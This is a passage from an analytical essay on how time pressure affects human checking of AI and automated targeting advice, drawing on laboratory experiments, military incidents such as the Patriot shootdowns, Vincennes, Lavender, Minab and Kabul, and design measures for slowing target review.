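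Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and participants did trust the robot more than was warranted. But they had little chance to discover that its advice was random. Nobody told them which answers were right, and although the robot had said it could make mistakes, it had also said it was built to process images. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have become suspicious because the robot disagreed with them half the time, but that rate would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement. Two independent observers who are each right 72% of the time will disagree in about 40% of cases, or about five times in twelve trials, compared with six for the robot.

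Participants also deferred more when they were unsure. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 49 out of 100 in answers they reversed after the robot disagreed and 66 in answers they kept. Taking advice when in doubt is sensible, but it makes bad advice most harmful when people most need help.

Extra time couldn't help them much because the symbol had disappeared, so they could only go over the same memory again. In the easier West Point rounds, people had much less time for their first answer, but they had a guide to check it against, and far fewer of them followed wrong advice. The experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole difference to the guide. Still, together they suggest that an unlimited pause would do little to help a pilot who can see only the machine's tag.

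People's own accounts of how they use advice are not a reliable substitute for this kind of test. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, people faced ethical dilemmas in military decisions and received advice from a robot or a human. None of those advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." They may have been sincere, but the question was about ethics. An operator can refuse to let a machine decide whether killing is right and still accept its identification of the man on the screen as a fighter, which may just as effectively determine whether he is killed.

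### When only the time changes

To isolate the effect of speed, researchers have to change only the deadline. Image search is a convenient task for this. Rieger and Manzey write in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support in a Visual Search Task* that time pressure usually makes people worse at searching images when they work alone, but that a decision-support system might cancel out this effect.

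Two laboratory experiments on luggage screening suggest that the effect of time pressure on people checking machine advice depends on when the advice arrives. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray, and worked alone or with software of high or low reliability. In the first experiment, the software gave its advice before participants saw the X-ray, and the shorter time worsened their performance with or without the software. In the second, they inspected the X-ray before seeing the advice, and the shorter time worsened performance only for those who worked alone. Time pressure never improved performance overall, and people using the software mostly did worse than the software would have done by itself.

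*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured reliance more directly. Participants used a set of logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Over-reliance was the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that participants ended up agreeing with. To create time pressure, a countdown showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien, which participants could exceed.

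In their first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the countdown. Among those who saw the AI's advice before answering, the countdown cut the average time from 48 to 39 seconds. Over-reliance rose from 51% to 56%, a change too small to rule out chance. But people who had worked with the countdown tended to stay fast in later blocks without it, which made the two conditions harder to compare.

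The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people had the countdown either throughout or not at all. This time, pressure significantly increased over-reliance among those who saw the advice first. Under pressure, people who answered before seeing the advice relied on it less than those who saw it first, but took longer. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements, presumably because people who accepted more of the AI's bad recommendations also accepted more of its good ones.

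If operators keep rushing after the time pressure ends, slowing the machine down to give them an extra minute on one difficult target may not make them more careful with it. The evidence for this habit comes from online volunteers treating fictional aliens, so it is only a reason to test whether real operators do the same. Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who over-relied on the machine's advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. A military could use a similar test to decide who should review targets.

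Swaroop and colleagues cite experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice. Time pressure sometimes raised their reliance on the advice and sometimes lowered it, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. A plausible explanation is that people who have to rush their first answer may be less sure of it and more open to correction, while those who have to rush after the advice arrives may not have time to take it in and so may keep their first answer.

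*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System for Strike Planning* used a task closer to military work, in which participants matched missiles to missions. Under time pressure, they used the automation significantly more often, but the way they solved the problem did not change significantly. Using a tool more often is compatible with deliberation, since a planner can have software do the arithmetic and still question the plan.

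More time does not always reduce deference to AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe one study, by Rastogi and colleagues, in which extra time made people less attached to the AI's answer and more likely to use their own knowledge. In another, by Levy and colleagues, people annotating clinical records spent longer on cases where the AI was wrong but were still less accurate on them. They may have sensed a problem but been unable to find it.

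Better explanations might help operators check machine advice. Tatasciore and Loft note in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* that more transparent automation can help people use it more accurately. But operators need time to read an explanation, and Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

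### When is a hurried check worth making?

Whether deferring to a machine under time pressure does harm depends largely on how reliable the machine is. In an experiment with a simulated drone, people had to detect targets using an automated aid. Those with less time relied on the aid more, which improved the results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

A simple formula explains why. Let r be the share of the machine's nominations that are right. The operator catches a share c of the wrong ones but mistakenly rejects a share f of the right ones. Together, they decide correctly in this share of cases:

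r(1 − f) + (1 − r)c

She improves on the machine only if she catches more errors than she rejects good nominations, that is, if (1 − r)c is greater than rf. This is hard when the machine is very reliable. Suppose 950 of its 1,000 nominations are right. She catches 30 of the 50 wrong ones but also rejects 38, or 4%, of the right ones. Together they make 58 mistakes, whereas the machine alone would have made 50.

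Suppose that she has half as much time and mostly accepts what she is given. She catches only 10 of the wrong nominations and rejects only 10 of the right ones. The total falls back to 50 mistakes, so researchers who recorded only accuracy would conclude that time pressure had helped. But attacks on wrong targets have doubled from 20 to 40.

But attacking a wrong target is usually worse than losing a valid one, except perhaps in missile defence. In this example, her slower check is better than the machine alone as long as attacking a wrong target is at least 27% worse than losing a valid one. For most targeting, then, how people respond to wrong advice matters more than how accurate they are overall.

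The experiments may also overstate how vigilant people would be at work. The AI in the alien task gave second-best or wrong advice 40% of the time, and the robot's advice was random. A military would be unlikely to field such unreliable software, and people check less when errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which reported more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. As a machine improves, it makes fewer errors, but its operator may also catch a smaller share of them.

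### Can training help?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on technology and decision-making helped the cadets resist wrong advice, but they acknowledge that their study cannot prove this because the cadets differed from the civilians in many other ways. The cadets had passed a selective admissions process and were much better at the task. They also took part three years after the civilians, by which time ChatGPT had familiarised many people with AI's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues consider the three-year gap unimportant because recognising an aircraft does not require knowledge of AI.

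The study's analysis makes it doubtful that general knowledge of AI was responsible. Cadets scored much higher than civilians on AI background, but once the analysis controlled for group, background did not predict who followed wrong advice. Practice scores did not predict it either. That result is harder to interpret, because people who are good at the task may trust themselves more, but they also have more right answers to abandon.

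The cadets may simply have been more stubborn than the civilians, which would protect them from bad advice but also make them miss good advice. They changed their answers after 14% of all recommendations, compared with 23% for the civilians. Elsewhere Kahn and colleagues give 6.5% and 11.6%, which does not match their tables, but the cadets switched less in both sets of figures. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the opposite was true of the civilians.

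One result suggests that the cadets were using some judgment and not just being stubborn. They switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing, whereas the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. A commander would want operators to consider a system's record, provided that the record is accurate. In the experiment, doing so gave the cadets no advantage because the advice was equally random under both labels.

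Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) randomly assigned training to 24 people who used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial plant. Those who experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly than the others, although the training did not eliminate the risk of following a wrong one. The experiment was small and did not involve weapons, but it supports planting errors in training as well as in tests.

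No one in these experiments received a stimulant, brain stimulation or a BCI, so the results cannot show how an augmented operator would treat wrong advice. The knapsack trial and DARPA's test of its threat-warning kit did not measure this either. A direct test would give augmented and ordinary operators the same nominations, with the same planted errors, and vary the time allowed for each from twelve to forty seconds. If augmented operators caught as many errors in twelve seconds as ordinary ones did in forty, without rejecting more good nominations, that would be evidence that they were still evaluating the advice at the faster pace.

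## What happened when operators had seconds, minutes or hours?

In the experiments, wrong answers hurt nobody and researchers decided how long people had. Investigators have also reconstructed real attacks in which people accepted false information or misread accurate information. These people had between a reported twenty seconds and eight hours. The eight-hour decision, over Kabul, was not the best informed, so time was not the most important factor. It also matters what people could have learned in the time they had and whether they were free to refuse.

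### A minute to fire: the Patriot batteries

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The display showed the supposed missile heading straight for the battery. The system queried the aircraft for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

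The board traced much of the error to earlier decisions by other people. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq might have. The army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had poor information about who else was flying.

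The board also judged that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. A short delay would have brought new information without anyone having to look for it. But the crew could not have known that, and a real missile would have hit them while they waited.

Ten days later another Patriot battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system had generated a false missile track. In Scharre's account, an officer told the crew to make the launchers ready, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired without anyone ordering it to.

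In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many more flights than missiles, even a rare error is dangerous. If the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. A crew trained to expect many enemy missiles and few friendly aircraft would not expect so many false alarms.

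### Under four minutes: the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation, the captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

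The ship's Aegis combat system recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told Rogers that it was descending and accelerating towards them. Fogarty thought that, under stress, they had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they were expecting.

Kahn and colleagues use the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. That overstates what Aegis did. It measured height, speed and transponder codes, and the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. They seem to have misread the system more than they distrusted it. An operator had picked up a military code, probably from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The displays also gave the current altitude without showing whether it was rising, so the crew had to compare successive readings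 during a gunfight.

Still, the Vincennes crew needed to look at their screen again, whereas the Patriot crew needed to doubt what was on theirs. Telling operators to be more sceptical of computers would have been good advice for the Patriot crew but possibly harmful for the Vincennes crew.

Other people reached the right answer in the time available. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, followed the same aircraft, saw that it was climbing and concluded that it was no threat. His ship was not in the gunfight, and he had no power to stop the Vincennes from firing. On the Vincennes, an officer called out that the contact might be a commercial flight. Rogers acknowledged this, but he was also hearing repeated reports that an attacker was descending.

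### Twenty seconds by choice: Lavender

Israeli intelligence officers reportedly spent twenty seconds on each human target in Gaza, although no missile was approaching them. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham of *+972 Magazine* described the Lavender software based on interviews with six of the officers. Lavender scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak it had marked up to 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each name, mainly to make sure that the target was a man, and felt he added nothing except a "stamp of approval".

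According to Abraham, an internal check of a sample had found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Confirming that a target was male would have saved hardly any of the men among them. Abraham's sources also said that the army did not require them to examine the intelligence behind a name, which, if true, makes this a clear case of ratification.

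The Israeli military denied this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. No public inquiry with access to the strike records has resolved the dispute.

Kahn and colleagues think reports that reviews lasted seconds were "likely incorrect". They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept, citing a 2024 article by Elizabeth Dwoskin of *The Washington Post*. They say this in a footnote and offer no further evidence, which is reason to be cautious about the twenty-second figure but not enough to refute it. The two explanations could also both be true, since Abraham's own sources said the length of the list depended on where the army set the bar for counting someone as a militant.

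In a made-up example, a strict threshold gives 10,000 names, of which 95% are right, and a looser one adds 27,000 names, of which 88% are right. Loosening the threshold raises the number of wrong names from 500 to 3,740 before any review. If the commander doesn't add reviewers, each one also has nearly four times as many names to check, and so less time for each.

Someone must have chosen the pace of twenty seconds per review. At that pace, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours of work. At ten minutes each, they take nearly 6,200 hours, which 26 people could do in a month of eight-hour days. An army at war could surely have found 26 people, but the extra time would have helped only if the reviewers could see the underlying intelligence.

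### Minutes to plan, years to notice: Minab

It is harder to say how long anyone had to prevent the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war. The best account so far is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which cites anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They said that two US Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

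Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports the experts' conclusion that the missiles were aimed at the school building itself, which would rule out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the base next door.

People had targeted the school because a US database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 builders had walled it off and given it separate entrances, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

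The officials partly blame haste. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first day, which left less time to finalise targets. With Maven, staff did much of the work on target lists in several minutes instead of hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

According to the same officials, some staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. If they assumed the record was sound because they saw no warning, they made what Skitka and her colleagues called an error of omission. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function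 to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the matter.

An earlier article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), cites former military officials who said that analysts had missed the changes in the images and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake and that a simple internet search could have prevented it. His article conflicts with the later account less than its headline suggests, because analysts left a wrong entry in the database and other people may then have trusted software to catch it.

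Albergotti's sources also say that human reviewers usually recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But a reviewer who did not compare new satellite photographs with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the entry. One recent photograph might have been enough to raise doubt, but another day with the same file would probably have changed nothing. Haste therefore mattered if it was the reason nobody obtained a recent photograph, and the public evidence does not establish that.

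Much else about Minab is unproven. The Decoder notes that nobody outside the military knows whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence. The site came out of Maven as a recommended target for the first day, but no public source shows how much the software contributed to that recommendation or whether a language model was involved. The Los Angeles Times says it is unclear whether a review by the civilian-harm team would have raised questions about the site.

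According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, United Nations investigators concluded that the United States relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry instead cited an outdated classification. Both accounts could be true, since a false report about a commander would seem more credible if the database listed the building as military. The investigators judged the attack reckless and a war crime, and the US State Department rejected their report.

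The Pentagon's findings might resolve some of this. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in mid-October that the investigation had been all but complete for months, though a Pentagon official said it was still going on. In late November, former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems had largely done what their programmers intended, and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. That judgment covers the whole campaign and does not explain how this building stayed on the list.

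Manson's artillery targeter, who repeatedly clicked "accept", seems to fit here, but nothing published connects him to Minab. GZERO Media's summary gives neither the date nor the location of his work. He was accepting potential targets as they appeared on his screen, which may have been a step well before anyone authorised a strike. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. Manson worries that the work leading up to that decision now moves too fast for people to cross-check it. A commander who receives a hundred accepted targets cannot tell which ones somebody examined.

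### Eight hours over Kabul

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, US forces expected another attack and had reports that it might involve a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in the city. They spotted one near a building they associated with Islamic State and followed it with drones for about eight hours. The driver made several stops, and men loaded containers into the car. When the driver parked in a courtyard, US forces fired a missile.

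He was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers almost certainly held water. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated and found no violation of the law. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though Said thought viewers could easily have missed this at the time.

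Here no software had nominated the target. People formed the false belief themselves, and eight hours of watching strengthened it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how that can happen:

odds after an observation = odds before × (probability of the observation if he is a bomber / probability if he is not)

Suppose the team initially put the chance that the driver was a bomber at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. An aid worker also makes stops and loads containers, so the likelihood ratio for each sighting should be close to 1, and a whole day of them should leave the estimate at about 20%. But if the team treated five such sightings as mildly suspicious, with a ratio of 1.5 each, they would multiply the odds by 7.6 and end up 65% sure. Watching for longer would have made them even more confident.

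They also had less than the full eight hours to decide. They could have held fire, but they feared the car would leave for the crowded airport, and the courtyard seemed a safer place to hit it than a busy street. They may have decided to launch in only minutes, after spending the rest of the day building the case for it.

### Did the time make the difference?

| Case | Time | Information | Freedom to refuse | What might have changed the outcome |
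|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | False classification | Yes, at the risk of their own lives | Waiting for the flight path to change |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Under four minutes | Accurate height and speed, one misleading code | Yes, at the risk of the ship | A second look at the altitude |
| Lavender, 2023–24 | Reportedly 20 seconds, which Israel disputes | A score, reportedly right 90% of the time | Unclear | Seeing the intelligence behind the name |
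| Minab, 2026 | Minutes for much of the list, years to correct the record | Outdated database entry | Yes, but no known doubt reached the commanders | A recent photograph or an internet search |
| Kabul, 2021 | Eight hours | Live video, misinterpreted | Yes, but with an attack expected | Someone looking for an innocent explanation |

In each of the four strikes, the people who could have stopped the attack lacked either the right information or a reason to look at it again. Carlson had both, but no authority over the Vincennes. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab had years, but no working channel to the people choosing targets. In Talbert's training exercise, by contrast, the analyst who found the missing man had a reason to doubt the software and was free to rewind the footage. An extra hour helps someone in that position. The team over Kabul had eight hours, but nothing they saw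 made them doubt enough to stop.

This pattern fits the cases, but five cases are too few to prove it. They differ in weapon, enemy, type of target and quality of information as well as in the time operators had, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one factor. In most of the inquiries, militaries were also investigating themselves, and the witnesses already knew that the attack had gone wrong.

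Looking only at famous failures can also distort the comparison between fast and slow decisions. Suppose a force makes 1,000 slow decisions and gets 1% of them wrong, and makes 100 fast ones and gets 5% wrong. It will have ten slow disasters and five fast ones. Someone who read only the inquiries would conclude that slow decisions are more dangerous, although the fast ones were five times as likely to go wrong. To correct for this, researchers would need records of similar decisions that turned out well, which armed forces rarely publish. The Patriot is a partial exception, because the Defense Science Board also counted its successes. It credited the batteries with stopping all nine ballistic missiles they engaged, some of which might have got through if crews had waited longer.

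## How can machines and procedures be slowed, and does it help?

The team over Kabul watched its target for eight hours and still killed an aid worker, so adding time improves decisions only if people use it well. Soldiers call deliberate waiting "tactical patience". In a 2023 blog post, Stewart and Hinds, advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argue that the extra time lets people see more, understand more and develop more options.

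Learning more about a target often means watching how people around it come and go, which militaries call pattern-of-life analysis. No software can speed this up. Old footage does not help much if conditions have changed, as they had in Kabul after the Taliban took over.

Officers understand a plan better when they do the planning themselves. If they have compared three plans, they know why they rejected two of them, which they may not know if software gives them a finished plan. Delay also creates options by giving another unit time to get into position or civilians time to leave after a warning. It can also allow the commander to decide against using force.

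Some militaries expect AI to give commanders longer for the final decision by doing the staff work faster. Stewart and Hinds think this oversimplifies targeting, because people need time throughout the process, not only at the end. But the effect of speeding up staff work depends on the step. A commander loses little if software searches a database in a second instead of an hour, but she loses more if it compares the plans for her, because she would have learned about the situation by comparing them herself.

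The main ways to slow the process are:

| Method | What triggers it | What stops | Who can release it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on nominations | A reviewer's queue is full | New targets for that reviewer | A supervisor | Software chooses which targets to drop |
| Minimum review time | A target appears on the screen | The approve button | Nobody, until the time is up | The reviewer waits without looking |
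| Judgment before advice | A target appears on the screen | Display of the software's answer | The reviewer, by recording a judgment | The reviewer enters anything to move on |
| Second reviewer | The first approval | The order to attack | The second reviewer | The second copies the first |
| Expiry date | The age of the last confirmation | Use of the target file | An analyst with new evidence | Someone renews the date without looking |
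| Limits on the weapon | A set time, boundary or number of attacks | Further attacks | The operator, with a new order | The limits are too wide |
| No attack by default | The veto window closes | The attack | The operator, by approving in time | The operator approves everything |

### Slowing the supply of targets

Without a cap, the pilot with five drones receives five nominations a minute and can properly check one and a half. After ten minutes she has 35 waiting, and a new one would wait 23 minutes. She would probably start skipping checks long before then.

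A cap set exactly at her capacity would still be too high, because nominations come in bursts. If they arrive at random and each check takes the same time, the average wait before she starts on one is:

wait = ρ / (2μ(1 − ρ))

Here μ is the number of checks she can do in a minute and ρ is the share of her capacity in use. At 80% of capacity the average wait is 80 seconds, but at 95% it is more than six minutes. A sensible cap therefore leaves her idle some of the time, which a commander may find hard to accept during a campaign.

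The military also has to decide what happens to targets above the cap. If software ranks all the targets and discards those above the cap, nobody sees what it left out, and the cap creates Talbert's triage trap. A supervisor could inspect a random sample of the discarded targets. The military should also decide in advance who can raise the cap and when. Stock exchanges decide in advance how far prices must fall before trading halts, so that nobody has to make that decision during a panic.

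A minimum review time is simpler, since the approve button stays inactive until the time is up. But a reviewer can wait out the time without reviewing anything. Norman and colleagues (2014) told some trainee doctors to diagnose written cases quickly and others to be careful and thorough. The careful group took longer but was no more accurate.

A uniform minimum also wastes time on easy cases. Suppose nine targets in ten need ten seconds and the tenth needs two minutes, so the average is 21 seconds. A minimum of 40 seconds raises the average to 48 and adds no time to the hard case, which was already getting two minutes.

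Rastogi and colleagues (2022) added time more selectively. People predicted students' results with help from an AI, and they got more time for cases in which the AI's confidence was lower. The extra time, combined with an explanation of the AI's answer, made people less likely to stick to that answer when it was wrong and the AI's confidence was low. But this method gives people the least time to catch errors made with high confidence. If a targeting system treated an old database entry as certain, as the Patriot's software in effect treated its missile track, reviewers would have little time to notice that the entry was out of date.

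Expiry dates guard against information that was once correct but is now out of date. Suppose 1% of the buildings on a target list change use each year. After nine years without a review, about 86 entries in a list of 1,000 would be wrong. With an expiry date, the software would not nominate a building until an analyst had confirmed its use again. The right interval might be a year for a bunker, a few weeks for a rented house and a minute for a moving vehicle.

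At Minab, builders had separated the school from the military compound by 2017. If the building's entry had expired every year, an analyst would have had to renew it about eight times before the strike in 2026. This might have saved the school if each renewal required a recent photograph and an answer to a question such as "what is this building used for now?" If renewal took one click, the entry might have stayed wrong but carried a recent date, which is more dangerous than a wrong entry that looks old.

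### Hiding the machine's answer

Psychologists have done the most work on holding back a machine's recommendation. In an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), 199 people chose substitute ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, others had to click a button to see it, and others had to wait about 30 seconds for it. These designs, called cognitive forcing functions, are meant to interrupt a quick answer and push people to think.

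Participants in these groups followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation or a statement of how certain the AI was. The designs did not eliminate over-reliance, and participants gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. A military that chose its interface based on operators' preferences might therefore reject the safest one, and it would still have to find out which operators benefit.

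Delay can help even if people do not have to record an answer. Park and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, found that people were better at judging an algorithm's accuracy when its output appeared more slowly. Some of them probably used the wait to form their own view. That would also explain why a delay before the recommendation can be more useful than the same delay after it, when the answer is already on the screen.

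Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied only 19 people, but all were veterinary radiologists doing their own job, examining X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional judgment before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the advice less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording a judgment first did not slow them overall, though it did slow the people treating imaginary aliens in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment.

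So this method partly replaces reliance on the machine with reliance on one's own first impression, which could be fatal in missile defence.

Hiding the tag also works less well in targeting. The software usually finds the object in the first place, so the pilot knows that it classified the object as suspicious. Designers could weaken this clue by adding objects that the software classifies as harmless. If these made up half of her list, she could infer very little from an object being on it, but she would have twice as many objects to examine.

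Designers can also make checking easier instead of making approval slower. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. People over-relied on it less when its explanations took less effort to check and when they had more to gain from a correct answer. A pilot who can bring up the civilian air routes with one tap may look at them in two seconds, but if she has to open another program, she may not look at them even during a forty-second pause.

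Nearly all of this evidence comes from civilian tasks such as menus, mazes and students' results, mostly with volunteers who lost little by being wrong. Experiments that last an hour cannot show whether military operators would try harder because lives are at stake, or become used to the forcing function after a thousand targets.

### A second pair of eyes

A second reviewer adds little if they usually defer to the first. Suppose two reviewers each catch half the wrong targets. If they work independently, together they miss only a quarter. But if the second sees the first's approval and simply accepts it four times out of five, they miss 45%, scarcely better than the 50% that one reviewer would miss alone.

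A second check can easily stop being independent of the first. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines at a children's hospital that required double checks for many doses. The nurses nearly always did the second check, but the person doing it usually knew the first nurse's answer already. Doses checked this way had no fewer errors than doses checked by one person. People may also make less effort if they expect someone else to catch mistakes. Cymek (2018) found that people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system checked it less than people who monitored it alone.

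Two reviewers who rely on the same file are not independent. Several people reviewed the building in Minab, but the database still listed it as military. Zhou and Greipl recommend that users be able to check a system's output against data from another source. One reviewer could work from the target file and the other from recent images and public maps. Neither would see the other's conclusion until both had recorded their own. A disagreement would stop the process until somebody explained it.

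The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* warns that software can also merge steps that different people used to carry out. One officer might have identified a vehicle, another judged whether it was a lawful target, and a third chosen the weapon. If one program does all three, people decide only whether to accept its plan. Separating the steps again would slow the process and give each person a smaller question to consider. Zhou and Greipl would go further and restrict some systems to certain tasks or contexts, and they are especially cautious about software that recommends what to do.

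### Limits built into the weapon

A military can also limit a weapon in advance so that it cannot do much before the people who launched it can respond. Puscas describes three accepted ways to control an autonomous weapon: through its settings, the environment where it is used, and what people can do while it operates. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, set out to turn such ideas into practical requirements. The most concrete requirements limit how long a weapon can search, over what area, and how many attacks it can make.

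A simple estimate shows how duration affects risk:

expected wrong attacks = d × w × v × t × e

Here d is the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre that resemble the target, w is the width of the strip the drone can see, v is its speed, t is the search time and e is the chance that the drone mistakes one of these vehicles for the target. Suppose there is one such vehicle in every 50 square kilometres and the drone misidentifies one in twenty. At 100 km/h, with a strip one kilometre wide, it would make an average of 0.1 wrong attacks in an hour and 0.9 in nine hours.

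Limiting the area to 20 square kilometres would reduce the average to about 0.02, as long as passing over the same vehicle again doesn't create a new chance of error. The operator could also look over that area herself before launch. A limit on the number of attacks stops a faulty swarm from repeating a mistake a hundred times before anyone notices, though it does not make the first mistake less likely.

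The British defence engineer Tony Gillespie has proposed a more general limit, which he calls "authorised power". Each person or machine in a system may take only certain actions without asking a superior. A drone might be allowed to follow a truck but have to ask before attacking it, or be allowed to attack only a certain type of radar within a marked zone. Before doing anything beyond its authority, it has to wait for a person to approve.

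This puts the pause where it is needed and lets the machine do harmless work at full speed. But some boundaries depend on the machine's own perception. A drone can reliably detect that it has left a zone or that an hour has passed, but if it misidentifies a bus as a missile launcher, it will also wrongly classify the attack as authorized. Limits on time, area and number of attacks are therefore safer than limits on target type alone.

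US policy, in Directive 3000.09, already requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area that commanders and operators intended, and otherwise to stop or get further instructions. But the directive sets no maximum time, so a commander could comply with a limit of ten minutes or ten hours.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, considers whether people could remain morally and legally responsible for a machine's actions, including those too fast for them to follow, by authorising them in advance. Tight limits on time and area make this more plausible, since less can change in an hour within a few square kilometres than in a day across a province. Sari's objection still applies, because nobody considers each target when the weapon selects it.

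### What happens when nobody answers?

At level 4 of Sharkey's scale, the weapon attacks unless the operator objects in time. A designer can reverse this default so that the weapon attacks only if the operator approves.

Suppose the pilot receives 100 nominations, ten of them wrong, and has no time to look at 30. If the wrong ones are evenly spread, attacking by default means 30 unexamined attacks, three of them on wrong targets. If nominations instead expire unless she approves them, she loses 27 valid targets but avoids those three mistakes. Her commander also gets a record of how many nominations expired, which is evidence that she receives too many.

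Commanders who dislike losing targets may press the operator to approve attacks faster. The system would then attack on her reflexive approval, whereas before it attacked unless she objected. Sharkey considers this unacceptable too, but it at least prevents a distracted operator or a broken radio link from resulting in a strike. A ship under missile attack needs its defenses to fire unless the operator objects, because doing nothing could sink it.

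### How pauses fail in practice

A delay can strengthen a mistake, as in Kabul, if everyone uses it to look for confirmation. A pause point should therefore come with a specific question, such as "What would we expect to see if the target were a civilian?" Unlike "Are you sure?", this gives people something to look for. Giving the question to someone who had no part in building the case also helps.

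People also get used to pauses. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors in hospitals override 49% to 96% of computer warnings about drug safety. Many of those warnings are trivial, so ignoring them is often reasonable, but the habit carries over to the important ones.

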